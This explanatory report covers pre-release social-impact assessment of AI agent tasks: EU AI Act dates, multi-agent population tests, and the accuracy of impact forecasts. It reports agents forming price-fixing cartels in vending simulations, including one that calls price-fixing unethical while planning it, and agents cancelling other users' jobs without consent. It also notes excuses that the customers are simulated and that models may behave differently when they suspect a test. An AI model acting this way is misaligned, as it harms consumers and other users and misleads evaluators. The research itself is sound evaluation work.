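The third item is broad enough for the hospital to include nurses' children, whose care depends on their parents' shifts. Most rubrics have nowhere to list them. But the hospital has to consider only its own use of the agent. If a nurse worked at two hospitals that both changed shifts at short notice, each could produce a complete assessment without mentioning that the shifts might clash.

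### Dates after the 2026 amendments

None of this has yet been tested in practice, because the EU has postponed the rules. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

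One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

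The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and set 23 July as the deadline for comments. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company planning a release in early 2027 can use the draft to sort its tasks, but some classifications will probably change, particularly for rotas.

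The transition rules also favour systems that are already on the market. According to the draft guidelines, a system released before a cut-off date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A tenfold increase in the number of shops using a rota agent would not be a design change.

### ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's sensitive uses

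Companies outside the scope of these laws can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025 that gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, who should approve it and what to record, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the people with an interest in the system, and likely benefits and harms.

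The ISO standard is voluntary, and the organisation that develops or uses the system answers the questions. Its scope is broad enough to include hotel guests and the families of shop staff. Assessors also describe the setting in which the system will run and could mention rivals' software there, but no separate item covers adoption by others. ISO doesn't collect completed assessments, so it is hard to know whether the guidance has changed any release.

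Microsoft has a longer record with an internal process it calls sensitive-use review. Employees must report a planned use of AI to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists then advise the team and can set conditions on the project.

The first of these triggers is broader than the EU's list in that it covers both access to housing and employment and the terms on which people get them. Systems that recommend rents or draw up shop rotas would seem to qualify, whatever data they used, but those that set petrol or hotel prices probably would not. The triggers concern what a system could do to a person and include no separate test for how many competitors have adopted it.

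Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions to the review team since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70 per cent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. These numbers show that employees use the process, but they don't show how often it changes a decision.

At least one review changed a release. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can produce a synthetic voice that closely resembles a real person's, so it can be used to narrate audiobooks but also to impersonate people. After a sensitive-use review, the company restricted who could buy the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks to make sure the speaker had taken part in creating the voice.

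This is better evidence than a completed form because the company accepted a smaller market for its product. But a reviewer can recognise the danger of an impersonated voice from a single recording. In a case about room prices, the reviewer would have to know what other hotels in the town were using to set prices, and then restrict a product that had worked well in every demonstration.

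## Testing many agents together before release

A pricing agent can do well in every demonstration at one hotel and still raise prices across a town once five of the town's eight hotels use it. A developer can look for such effects before release with a population test, in which many agents act at once in a shared market or on a shared resource and testers measure their joint effect. Researchers have run such tests on simulated roads, computer servers and shops.

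### What a population test adds

In a population test, the tester gives every agent its own instructions and history and lets them all act for many rounds. Each agent's choice changes the conditions that the others face in the next round, whereas in a test of a single agent, everyone else follows a script. The tester then compares the outcome with a benchmark, such as the price that competing hotels would charge.

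A habit that works well for one agent can fail when every agent has it. Suppose an agent drives to work on whichever of two roads was emptier yesterday. It arrives early when tested alone in scripted traffic. But if every driver uses the same agent, they all take the same road and fill it, and the next day they all switch to the other.

### Fifty agents on two roads

Something very close to this happened when Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents a choice between two identical roads for 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini that knew the rules and its own roads and journey times over the previous five days. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the journey on it lasts

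20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

With 25 drivers on each road, every journey takes 20 + 80 × 25/50 = 60 minutes, which is the lowest possible average. If 48 of the 50 drivers, or 96 per cent, crowd onto one road, they take 96.8 minutes each while the other two take 23.2, and the average is 93.9. In general, if a share *p* of drivers takes one road, the average journey in minutes is

60 + 160(*p* − ½)².

The formula squares the imbalance, so a small imbalance adds little to the average time. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes, while a 96:4 split adds 33.9.

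The researchers ran four versions of the experiment ten times each, changing only the message that all the agents received every morning.

| Morning message | Average journey (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's journey times on both roads | 71 | About two-thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Split fairly evenly |
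| The same tip, plus one sentence of warning | 95 | About 96 per cent stayed on one road |

The agents were warned that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Most agents stayed where they were to avoid the expected crowd. Since hardly anyone moved, the recommended road remained almost empty, and the agents received the same recommendation the next morning. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 72 minutes by switching alone, yet all ten groups stayed stuck even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

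A tester who read one agent's explanation would probably have approved of it. In a sample of 2,750 explanations, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding onto one, a reasonable concern in traffic. The explanations may not reflect how the model decided, but either way, the problem was that 48 agents had the same concern on the same morning.

Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20, where agents who weren't warned received yesterday's journey times, the average journey took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. A developer could therefore reduce the harm by changing who receives a message, without changing the model.

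### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. The human groups averaged 62 minutes whether they received journey times or the tip with the warning. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with journey times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

People may have done better than the agents because they differed more from one another. Some followed the tip nearly every day and others nearly always avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. Of 120 people who received the warning, 11 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

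Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. They knew that some drivers were AI systems, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

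As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With ten agents, the overall average journey time was within a tenth of a minute of an all-human group's, but the agents' journeys took nine minutes longer than the people's. A tester who looked only at the overall average would have missed this difference.

The outsiders gained here. If the agents had been driving for real customers, those customers would have lost time and people without an agent would have saved it. In other settings the outsiders could be worse off, so anyone running a population test should report results separately for the agents' users and for everyone else.

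### How far the result depends on the model

Other models did not lock onto one road. The warning added only about three minutes to the average journey with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini stopped locking onto one road when the researchers enabled reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. With the warning, its average journey took 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with about 92 without reasoning.

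Reasoning does not always solve the problem. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, locked in on all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five in which it received the tip without the warning. A developer who had tested GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning and then switched to Luna would have gone from a moderate delay to a severe one.

The prompts may also have encouraged second-guessing, because they all told the agents to consider how others might react to the same information. All the agents in each group ran on the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have spread out more evenly.

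### Shared servers and separate agents for each user

The same three researchers tested another remedy in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In the final round, nine agents each had one unfinished job. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents learned that server A had completed a job after a breakdown, although the status report still listed the server as unavailable.

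With four of the five models tested, nearly every request then went to A, which completed six jobs while B was idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed about five jobs. Nine identical agents, each choosing at random with the best possible odds, would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

Giving each agent a different number helped GPT-6.1 Sol use both servers. It also raised Gemini's average from 5.04 completed jobs to 7.25, although nobody told the agents what to do with the numbers. Luna barely improved, and Haiku kept choosing A even when told how many other agents were active. A developer would have to test this remedy on its own model.

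The loss also depended on how busy the servers were. If *n* jobs remain, *h* rounds are left, and the servers can process *a* and *b* jobs per round, sending everything to A leaves this many jobs needlessly unfinished:

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*).

With nine jobs and one round, the result is 8 − 6 = 2. It is zero with six jobs, because A can process them all, and also zero with nine jobs and two rounds. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly in all three cases. A tester who ran a population test only at low demand would have found nothing wrong, even though the agents were already making the choice that causes trouble at high demand. Testers should therefore keep adding work until the resource is full.

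A team can also be compared with a single agent, as Paliskara and colleagues did. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Teams with one agent per user achieved 30 per cent when the agents could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not.

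Larger teams were less active. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. A trial with four users would therefore have missed most of the problem.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. As in the example of the two roads, a good total could hide a loss to particular people.

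Some fixes were simple. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without the clearer instructions achieved 84.3 per cent.

Coordination between competing businesses can itself be harmful. An agent that allocates computing time among eight researchers may make them all better off, but if it set prices for eight rival hotels, the hotels would in effect be a cartel.

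### When pricing agents keep prices high

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which conditions make high prices more likely. The sellers were agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and each offered a product that cost $1 to supply. Every round, they set prices after seeing their own results and, in most versions, their rivals' past prices. They could not send messages.

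Two sellers competing independently would charge $1.47, and a single owner of both would charge $1.92. "Patient" agents had instructions to value a dollar of profit in the next round at 95 cents today, while short-sighted agents counted only profit from the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
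| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. A Q-learning program did not respond to the DeepSeek agent's attempts to hold prices steady, and the two never settled on a high price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one gave much less protection against high prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

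Prices with three to five sellers were further above competitive levels than the reported comparison suggests. Keppo and colleagues compare them with $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Solving their demand model for larger markets gives competitive prices of about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The observed prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above those levels. Three agents charged almost exactly what a single owner of all three businesses would. The five-seller figure is an underestimate because it is based on the average of the *lowest* price in each run's final round.

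Switching models changed prices more than most of the conditions in the table did. Two patient agents running on GPT-5 mini charged $2.31, 57 per cent above the competitive price. The average was still 36 per cent above it when one of the two was short-sighted, and 42 per cent above it when one could not see its rival's prices. Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models, but with GPT-5 mini most of the overcharge remained.

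The hypothetical firm therefore has to consider how the hotels in a town set their prices, as well as how many hotels there are. Eight hotels that all use the same patient agent may compete less than eight that each use a different pricing method. A hotel could also make its agent patient after buying it, by adding a line to the prompt.

### Three ways to bring prices down

Before testing any remedy, Garra (2026) showed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* how much the prompt affects prices. Two sellers using DeepSeek-V3.1 charged an average of $1.73 when instructed not to undermine profitability, and $1.40 when encouraged to try riskier experiments and told that lower prices usually sell more. The competitive price was again $1.47.

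Garra then tried three remedies on sellers with the profit-protecting prompt:

- A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price to $1.58.
- Deducting expected damages from a seller's profit, which grew the longer it overcharged, lowered the price to $1.51. The agents saw only their reduced profit and did not know the rule.
- Adding a third seller with random prices around $1.47 brought the two agents down to $1.33, below the competitive price of $1.38 for the new market.

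Part of the third seller's effect was ordinary competition for customers. The differences between the remedies are uncertain because each combination of prompt and remedy had only seven runs, all on one model.

Keppo and colleagues got a much stronger effect from an instruction alone. When they told GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Their instruction directly prohibited a behaviour, whereas Garra's warning mentioned monitoring, and the two experiments also used different models. The hypothetical firm could put such an instruction in its pricing agent's prompt, but a hotel that can edit the prompt has a financial reason to delete it.

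### Price agreements in the Vending-Bench Arena

The sellers in these experiments could influence each other only through prices. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business tasks, also lets agents write to each other in its Vending-Bench Arena. In this simulation, the agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a year and try to finish with as much money as possible.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an early round. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes some improvement by May, when Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels but less than earlier models did. The trend reversed in June, when, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every price agreement in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join such agreements, but GPT-5.5 never did.

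In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even this large gap is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive, because two equally collusive models with 12 runs each would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

The next round brought together GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. This saved customers only one cent a bottle at that point, even though it made the agreement look like a failure. Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

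Interviewing a single agent could have falsely reassured testers. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. Testers would not have detected this behaviour from profits either, because Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals.

### High prices without threats

Some German petrol stations began to match price cuts quickly after adopting pricing software, so an inspector might look for agents that punish lower prices. The prospect of retaliation seems to influence some language models. Garra describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues rewrote an agent's notes to express worry about a price war, and the agent then charged more.

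Prices can also stay high when no seller threatens another. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, proved this for a market where one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other sets the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. The result holds even if the second seller never reacts to the first.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, two hotels each have room for every guest in town. A room costs 40 to service, and guests choose the cheaper hotel as long as it charges no more than 140. Hotel A tries many prices and settles on the one that earns it the most on average. Hotel B picks 140 or 88 at random each night without looking at A's price.

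- If A charges 87, it undercuts B every night and earns 47 per guest.
- If A charges 139, it undercuts B on only half the nights but earns 99 each time, an average of 49.5.

Hotel A therefore settles on 139. Hotel B gets the guests on the nights it charges 88, so it earns 24 on average. Any fixed price would earn B less in the long run, because A would learn to undercut it. Guests pay 113.5 on average, whereas ordinary competition between two such hotels would bring the price down almost to 40.

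An inspector who examined each hotel's algorithm separately would find nothing suspicious. Hotel A's algorithm looks for the most profitable price, and would charge much less if its rival's algorithm did the same. Hotel B's algorithm ignores competitors. Both would pass under Clark and Ershov's proposal to flag algorithms that punish price cuts. To find the overcharge, a tester has to run the two together and compare the resulting price with the competitive benchmark.

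Keppo and colleagues similarly argue for measuring prices instead of trying to work out why a model set them, since nobody can yet fully trace how a language model arrives at a price.

### A test for the hotel-pricing agent

The hypothetical firm could test its pricing agent before release along these lines:

1. **Build a simulated town.** It has eight hotels with 50 rooms each, and guests whose budgets and preferences match past booking records. Because the firm sets costs and demand itself, it can calculate the competitive price for every night.
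2. **Add realistic rivals.** Hotels without the agent follow pricing rules fitted to real managers' past decisions. A few could use a competing product or have a human manager.
3. **Vary the adoption share.** The firm runs the town for a year with the agent in none, two, four, six and then all eight hotels, and repeats each version 20 times.
4. **Measure the effect on outsiders.** The firm records how far prices exceed the competitive level, how many rooms stay empty, and what happens to the profits of hotels without the agent.
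5. **Change the conditions.** Where prices rise, the firm repeats the runs with another model, with prompts that a hotel might plausibly write, and in both high and low season.

The third step takes about 146,000 pricing decisions, compared with 118,000 route choices in the main two-road experiment. Later variations could take far more computing. Paliskara and colleagues published 74 scenarios, and running each one once with every arrangement of agents takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another.

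The repeats are necessary because chance can move the average. If a town's average price typically varied by 6 from one run to the next (the standard deviation), 20 runs at each adoption level would measure the difference between two levels to within about 4, while seven runs would leave a margin of more than 6.

Suppose the competitive price is 90 and the average price is 91 with two hotels using the agent, 93 with four and 108 with six. Only the rise with six hotels would exceed the margin of error. The firm could then label the task low-risk when hotels using the agent have no more than half of a town's rooms, and investigate further before more hotels signed up. It should decide before seeing the results how large a rise matters, because it would earn more by choosing a generous limit afterwards.

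The firm would still struggle to represent its competitors' agents in the test. It can buy rival products or build imitations of them, but it cannot see other developers' private prompts or predict which model they will use next year.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Field evidence offers some support for these simulations. In small German petrol markets, margins rose only when every station adopted pricing software. Similarly, in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices stayed closer to the competitive level when one seller used a different kind of algorithm. The comparison is loose because the petrol researchers could not see which programs the stations used. The field evidence supports the idea that similarity matters, but does not confirm that prices would rise by 22 per cent or any other amount.

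Even within the simulations, the size of an effect is unstable. In one server experiment, the share of Luna's requests that went to the repaired server before the agents learned it was working ranged from 27 to 52 per cent between repeats. A finding that prices rise as adoption grows is probably more dependable than an estimate of how much they rise, provided the finding holds across several models and prompts.

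Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that a market is artificial. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often excused its conduct on the grounds that nobody real would be hurt. In one case it considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It might compete more honestly if the customers were real, so the test could exaggerate the harm. But a model that suspects it is in a safety test could instead behave better than it would in a real town.

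Real customers can exploit an agent, too. In a small shop that Anthropic opened in its San Francisco office, a version of Claude lost money after employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. None of the pricing experiments described here let customers haggle. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had by then installed seven real vending machines run by AI agents. The machines were spread across several companies' offices, so they reveal little about how agents compete for the same customers.

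Hotels differ from the simulated sellers in other ways. They can fill up, guests book at different times, and a traveller who dislikes the prices can stay in the next town. The firm could check whether its simulator handles these features by running a past season with no agents. If the simulated hotels charged 95 on an August weekend when the real ones had charged 130, the firm would need to fix the simulator before relying on any threshold it produced.

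## How accurate predictions of social impact have been

The hypothetical firm cannot build a simulated town for every task on its list, so someone has to judge from written descriptions which tasks need one. That only helps if people make such judgements reasonably well. AI agents are too new to have a long record of predictions and outcomes, but governments have been predicting the effects of dams, roads and housing since the 1970s, and researchers have compared those predictions with what happened.

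### Dams, highways and housing estates

A 1969 law requires US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before a major project. These statements also cover effects on jobs, schools and safety. Paul Culhane, whose audit appears in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), found 1,105 forecasts in 29 statements, and 40 per cent of the forecasts were about social effects. Culhane's team then checked 239 of the forecasts by looking for records and interviewing people who knew the projects.

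| How the forecast turned out | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not wrong, but vague, obvious or not yet testable | 85 | 36% |
| Wrong about the size, disputed or otherwise doubtful | 65 | 27% |
| Contradicted by events, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any outcome would have fit them. For a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, officials wrote that the school system had room for the extra pupils. The local school's enrolment had fallen from almost 600 to 300, so the forecast would have held whether the development sent it no pupils or 300. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts included a number for the effect, and only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability.

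The clearest errors often concerned what people would do. The Army Corps of Engineers deepened a channel near Boston so that fewer, larger tankers could carry the same cargo. But the number of large ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the power station that was their main customer closed its wharf at about the same time. According to the impact statement for a housing estate in Virginia, there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range. In April 1983, a group of military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen bullets.

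Forecasts of controversial effects were the least accurate, averaging 2.29 on Culhane's four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for all forecasts. Social forecasts averaged 3.00, the highest of the four main subjects, but about a third of them were rated as they were because they were vague.

The audit's findings on overlooked effects are more encouraging. In interviews, the auditors found only three effects that were missing from the statements, two of them minor and beneficial, and five that the statements had badly understated. However, the auditors relied mostly on existing records and people's memories, which would tend to miss slow or scattered harm.

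Audits elsewhere found a similar pattern. In Britain, auditors examined 865 predictions from 28 projects but could check only 488, because the rest were vague, lacked data or depended on timing. They judged 79 per cent of the 488 accurate or nearly accurate, and found only six effects that nobody had predicted. A national audit in Australia kept only testable predictions with numbers and measured how close they came to the actual effects, rather than how many were right. Average accuracy was 44 per cent, with 33 per cent where the effect was worse than expected and 53 per cent elsewhere.

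Assessors seem fairly good at identifying the kinds of effect a project will have, but much worse at estimating their size. Sorting tasks into a few tiers takes less precision than forecasting, say, traffic noise in decibels, but it still requires telling large effects from small ones. An agent task is also harder to assess than a dam, because it can spread to many places and rival firms can copy it.

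EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that impact statements still tend to be vague and to leave out uncertainty, partly because their writers want to look confident. Culhane argues that even vague forecasts can serve the statements' purpose, which is to make agencies think and to let others scrutinise their plans. But a firm cannot learn from a label that no outcome could contradict, such as "Hotel pricing may affect guests". It could learn from "With agents pricing 60 per cent of a town's rooms, prices will be at least 5 per cent above the competitive level", because prices might turn out to be lower than that.

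### The risks developers and researchers name

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks people name with the harms reported in the news. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content. Nearly 53,000 of the sections still contained the template's request to fill them in.

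Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which represent researchers' views, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which is built from media reports.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
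| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Of the risks developers mentioned, 44 per cent concerned discrimination and toxic content, and 37 per cent concerned technical failures. These categories made up 27 and 24 per cent of incidents respectively, so the developers' main worries were reasonable. But at most 0.3 per cent of the risks they mentioned fell in the subcategory that covers shop rotas, inequality and worse jobs. The hypothetical firm could miss these effects too, because developers would probably fill in most of each task's record.

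The table cannot show whether researchers worry too much about socioeconomic harm. Rao and colleagues defend them, arguing that such harm builds up slowly and is less likely to make the news. Journalists can report a flash crash on the day it happens, but not an extra $25 a month on the rent or a rota that arrives two days before the shift. If someone had flagged rent-setting software in 2010, a check against news reports a few years later would probably have counted the flag as a false alarm. Economists needed years of data on rents and occupancy to find the effect.

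Copying also affects the developers' percentages. The comparison counted duplicates, and 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the concerns listed for a few popular models strongly affect the percentages.

### Whether assessors agree with each other

Two assessors can agree about most tasks and still disagree about the important ones. Suppose each of them reviews 100 tasks and flags ten, but only five tasks appear on both lists. They agree on 90 tasks, the five they both flagged and the 85 they both passed. That sounds impressive until one considers that two people who each flagged ten tasks at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieve:

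kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 requirements that the EU AI Act places on high-risk systems. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about which requirements concern documentation and least about which address a risk specific to AI, which takes more judgement. Scoring a task's effect on outsiders is closer to the second question, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even ARC's twelve dimensions leave room for subjective scoring.

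Assessors had difficulty classifying systems under the draft AI Act. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) examined 106 AI systems used in ordinary company departments. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk, 42 per cent as low-risk and 40 per cent as unclear, and found one system that might be banned. The share of high-risk systems could thus have been between 18 and 58 per cent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent. In human resources, nine systems out of ten were clearly high-risk, while in accounting and finance seven out of ten were unclear. One difficulty was deciding what counts as a "task" in the entry on allocating work. That entry still leaves the classification of a shop rota uncertain.

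An assessor's profession also affects which high-risk cases they recognise. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which also used the draft law, only the computer scientists on the team recognised some of these cases, and only the lawyer recognised others.

A follow-up under the final law, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German start-ups by their riskiest product. It could not classify 69 of them, or 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the earlier study. The drop may be due as much to the change of method and sample as to clearer wording in the law.

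Experts agree on how to classify clear cases but not unusual ones. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), all five experts considered a hiring tool high-risk. For a second, more unusual tool, three chose high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation did not give enough information to support the rule that determined the risk class.

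Non-experts will do most of the sorting. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online questionnaire for assigning a system to a risk class. Of the small group the researchers watched, only half felt confident classifying a system alone. They struggled most with systems that had many functions or were still in development, which describes a general-purpose agent before release. Some also answered questions about intended use by imagining misuse. The study did not check whether their answers were correct.

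Language models are more consistent than people on at least one related task. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models and three human annotators labelled potentially harmful conversations using the same written definitions. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators in all three categories of harm. Some annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so when they labelled a conversation as financial harm, they did not also label it as non-violent crime. A firm can avoid that mistake by asking about each kind of harm separately.

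Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. If three models all assume that a manager's approval makes a rota harmless, they will all give it the same wrong label. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Automated classification scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but had difficulty telling the two lower classes apart because the Act does not define them clearly. Petrol and hotel pricing fall outside the high-risk class, so automated classification would be least useful for tasks like these, which the Act does not single out.

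All these tests concern legal classes or harmful conversations. Assessors could well agree less about effects on outsiders, since they would also have to guess how many organisations will use the agent.

### Forecasts of adoption

Predictions of AI's overall impact on society have tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Most forecasters had expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

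Forecasts of what AI can do were less accurate. Todd predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people in an earlier tournament also underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

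In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close, but one for cybersecurity was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in 2026 revenue across the leading companies may prove too high. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so rapid progress in models doesn't by itself mean rapid social change.

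A moderate error in forecasting adoption can matter when harm grows with adoption. Suppose the firm expects its agent and similar ones to price 35 per cent of a town's rooms within a year. If adoption exceeds that forecast by the same proportion as AI-assisted work did, the share will be 50 per cent. If hotels decide independently, the chance that two neighbouring hotels both use such an agent doubles from about 12 to 25 per cent. An effect that depends on neighbours reacting to each other would be about twice as large as the firm predicted.

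The firm should not simply add 40 per cent to every forecast, because the share of all work done with AI is a poor guide to the use of one product in one seaside town, and companies can overestimate their own sales. Of the groups Todd scored, only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If the town reaches a given adoption share a year early, a threshold based on that share is still correct, but a label such as "low-risk until 2028" is not.

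### A screen for 1,000 tasks

How accurately developers need to sort tasks depends on how rare harmful tasks are and how the developers handle flagged tasks. Suppose they screen 1,000 tasks, 20 of which would cause large harm to outsiders. The screen catches 80 per cent of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
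| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only one flag in seven is correct, but the flags are still very informative. A task's chance of being harmful rises from 2 per cent to 14 per cent if the screen flags it, and falls to less than half a per cent if it doesn't.

If a flag meant a ban, the developers would give up 98 harmless products to stop 16 harmful ones, which is hard to justify unless the harm is very large. If a flag leads to a closer look, the bargain is much better. Say that a closer look costs $5,000 and always gives the right answer:

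- Reviewing the 114 flagged tasks costs $570,000 and finds 16 harmful ones, at about $36,000 each.
- Reviewing 114 tasks chosen at random costs the same and finds about two, at $250,000 each.
- Reviewing the 886 unflagged tasks as well costs another $4.4 million and finds the last four, at $1.1 million each.

The screen is worth having if finding a harmful task in time prevents between $36,000 and $1.1 million of harm on average. Above that range, developers should review every task instead. Some documented cases were far above it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the harm from rent-setting software at over $1 billion a year, and missing a single case of that size would outweigh all the savings from screening. A cheap screen makes most sense where the worst plausible harm is moderate. A task that could affect millions of households should get a full review whatever its score.

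If 200 of the 1,000 tasks were harmful, the same screen would produce 160 hits and 80 false alarms, so a much larger share of its flags, two in three, would be correct. But if the developers' existing ratings for immediate harm would already have sent six of the original 16 hits to review, the new screen would add only ten.

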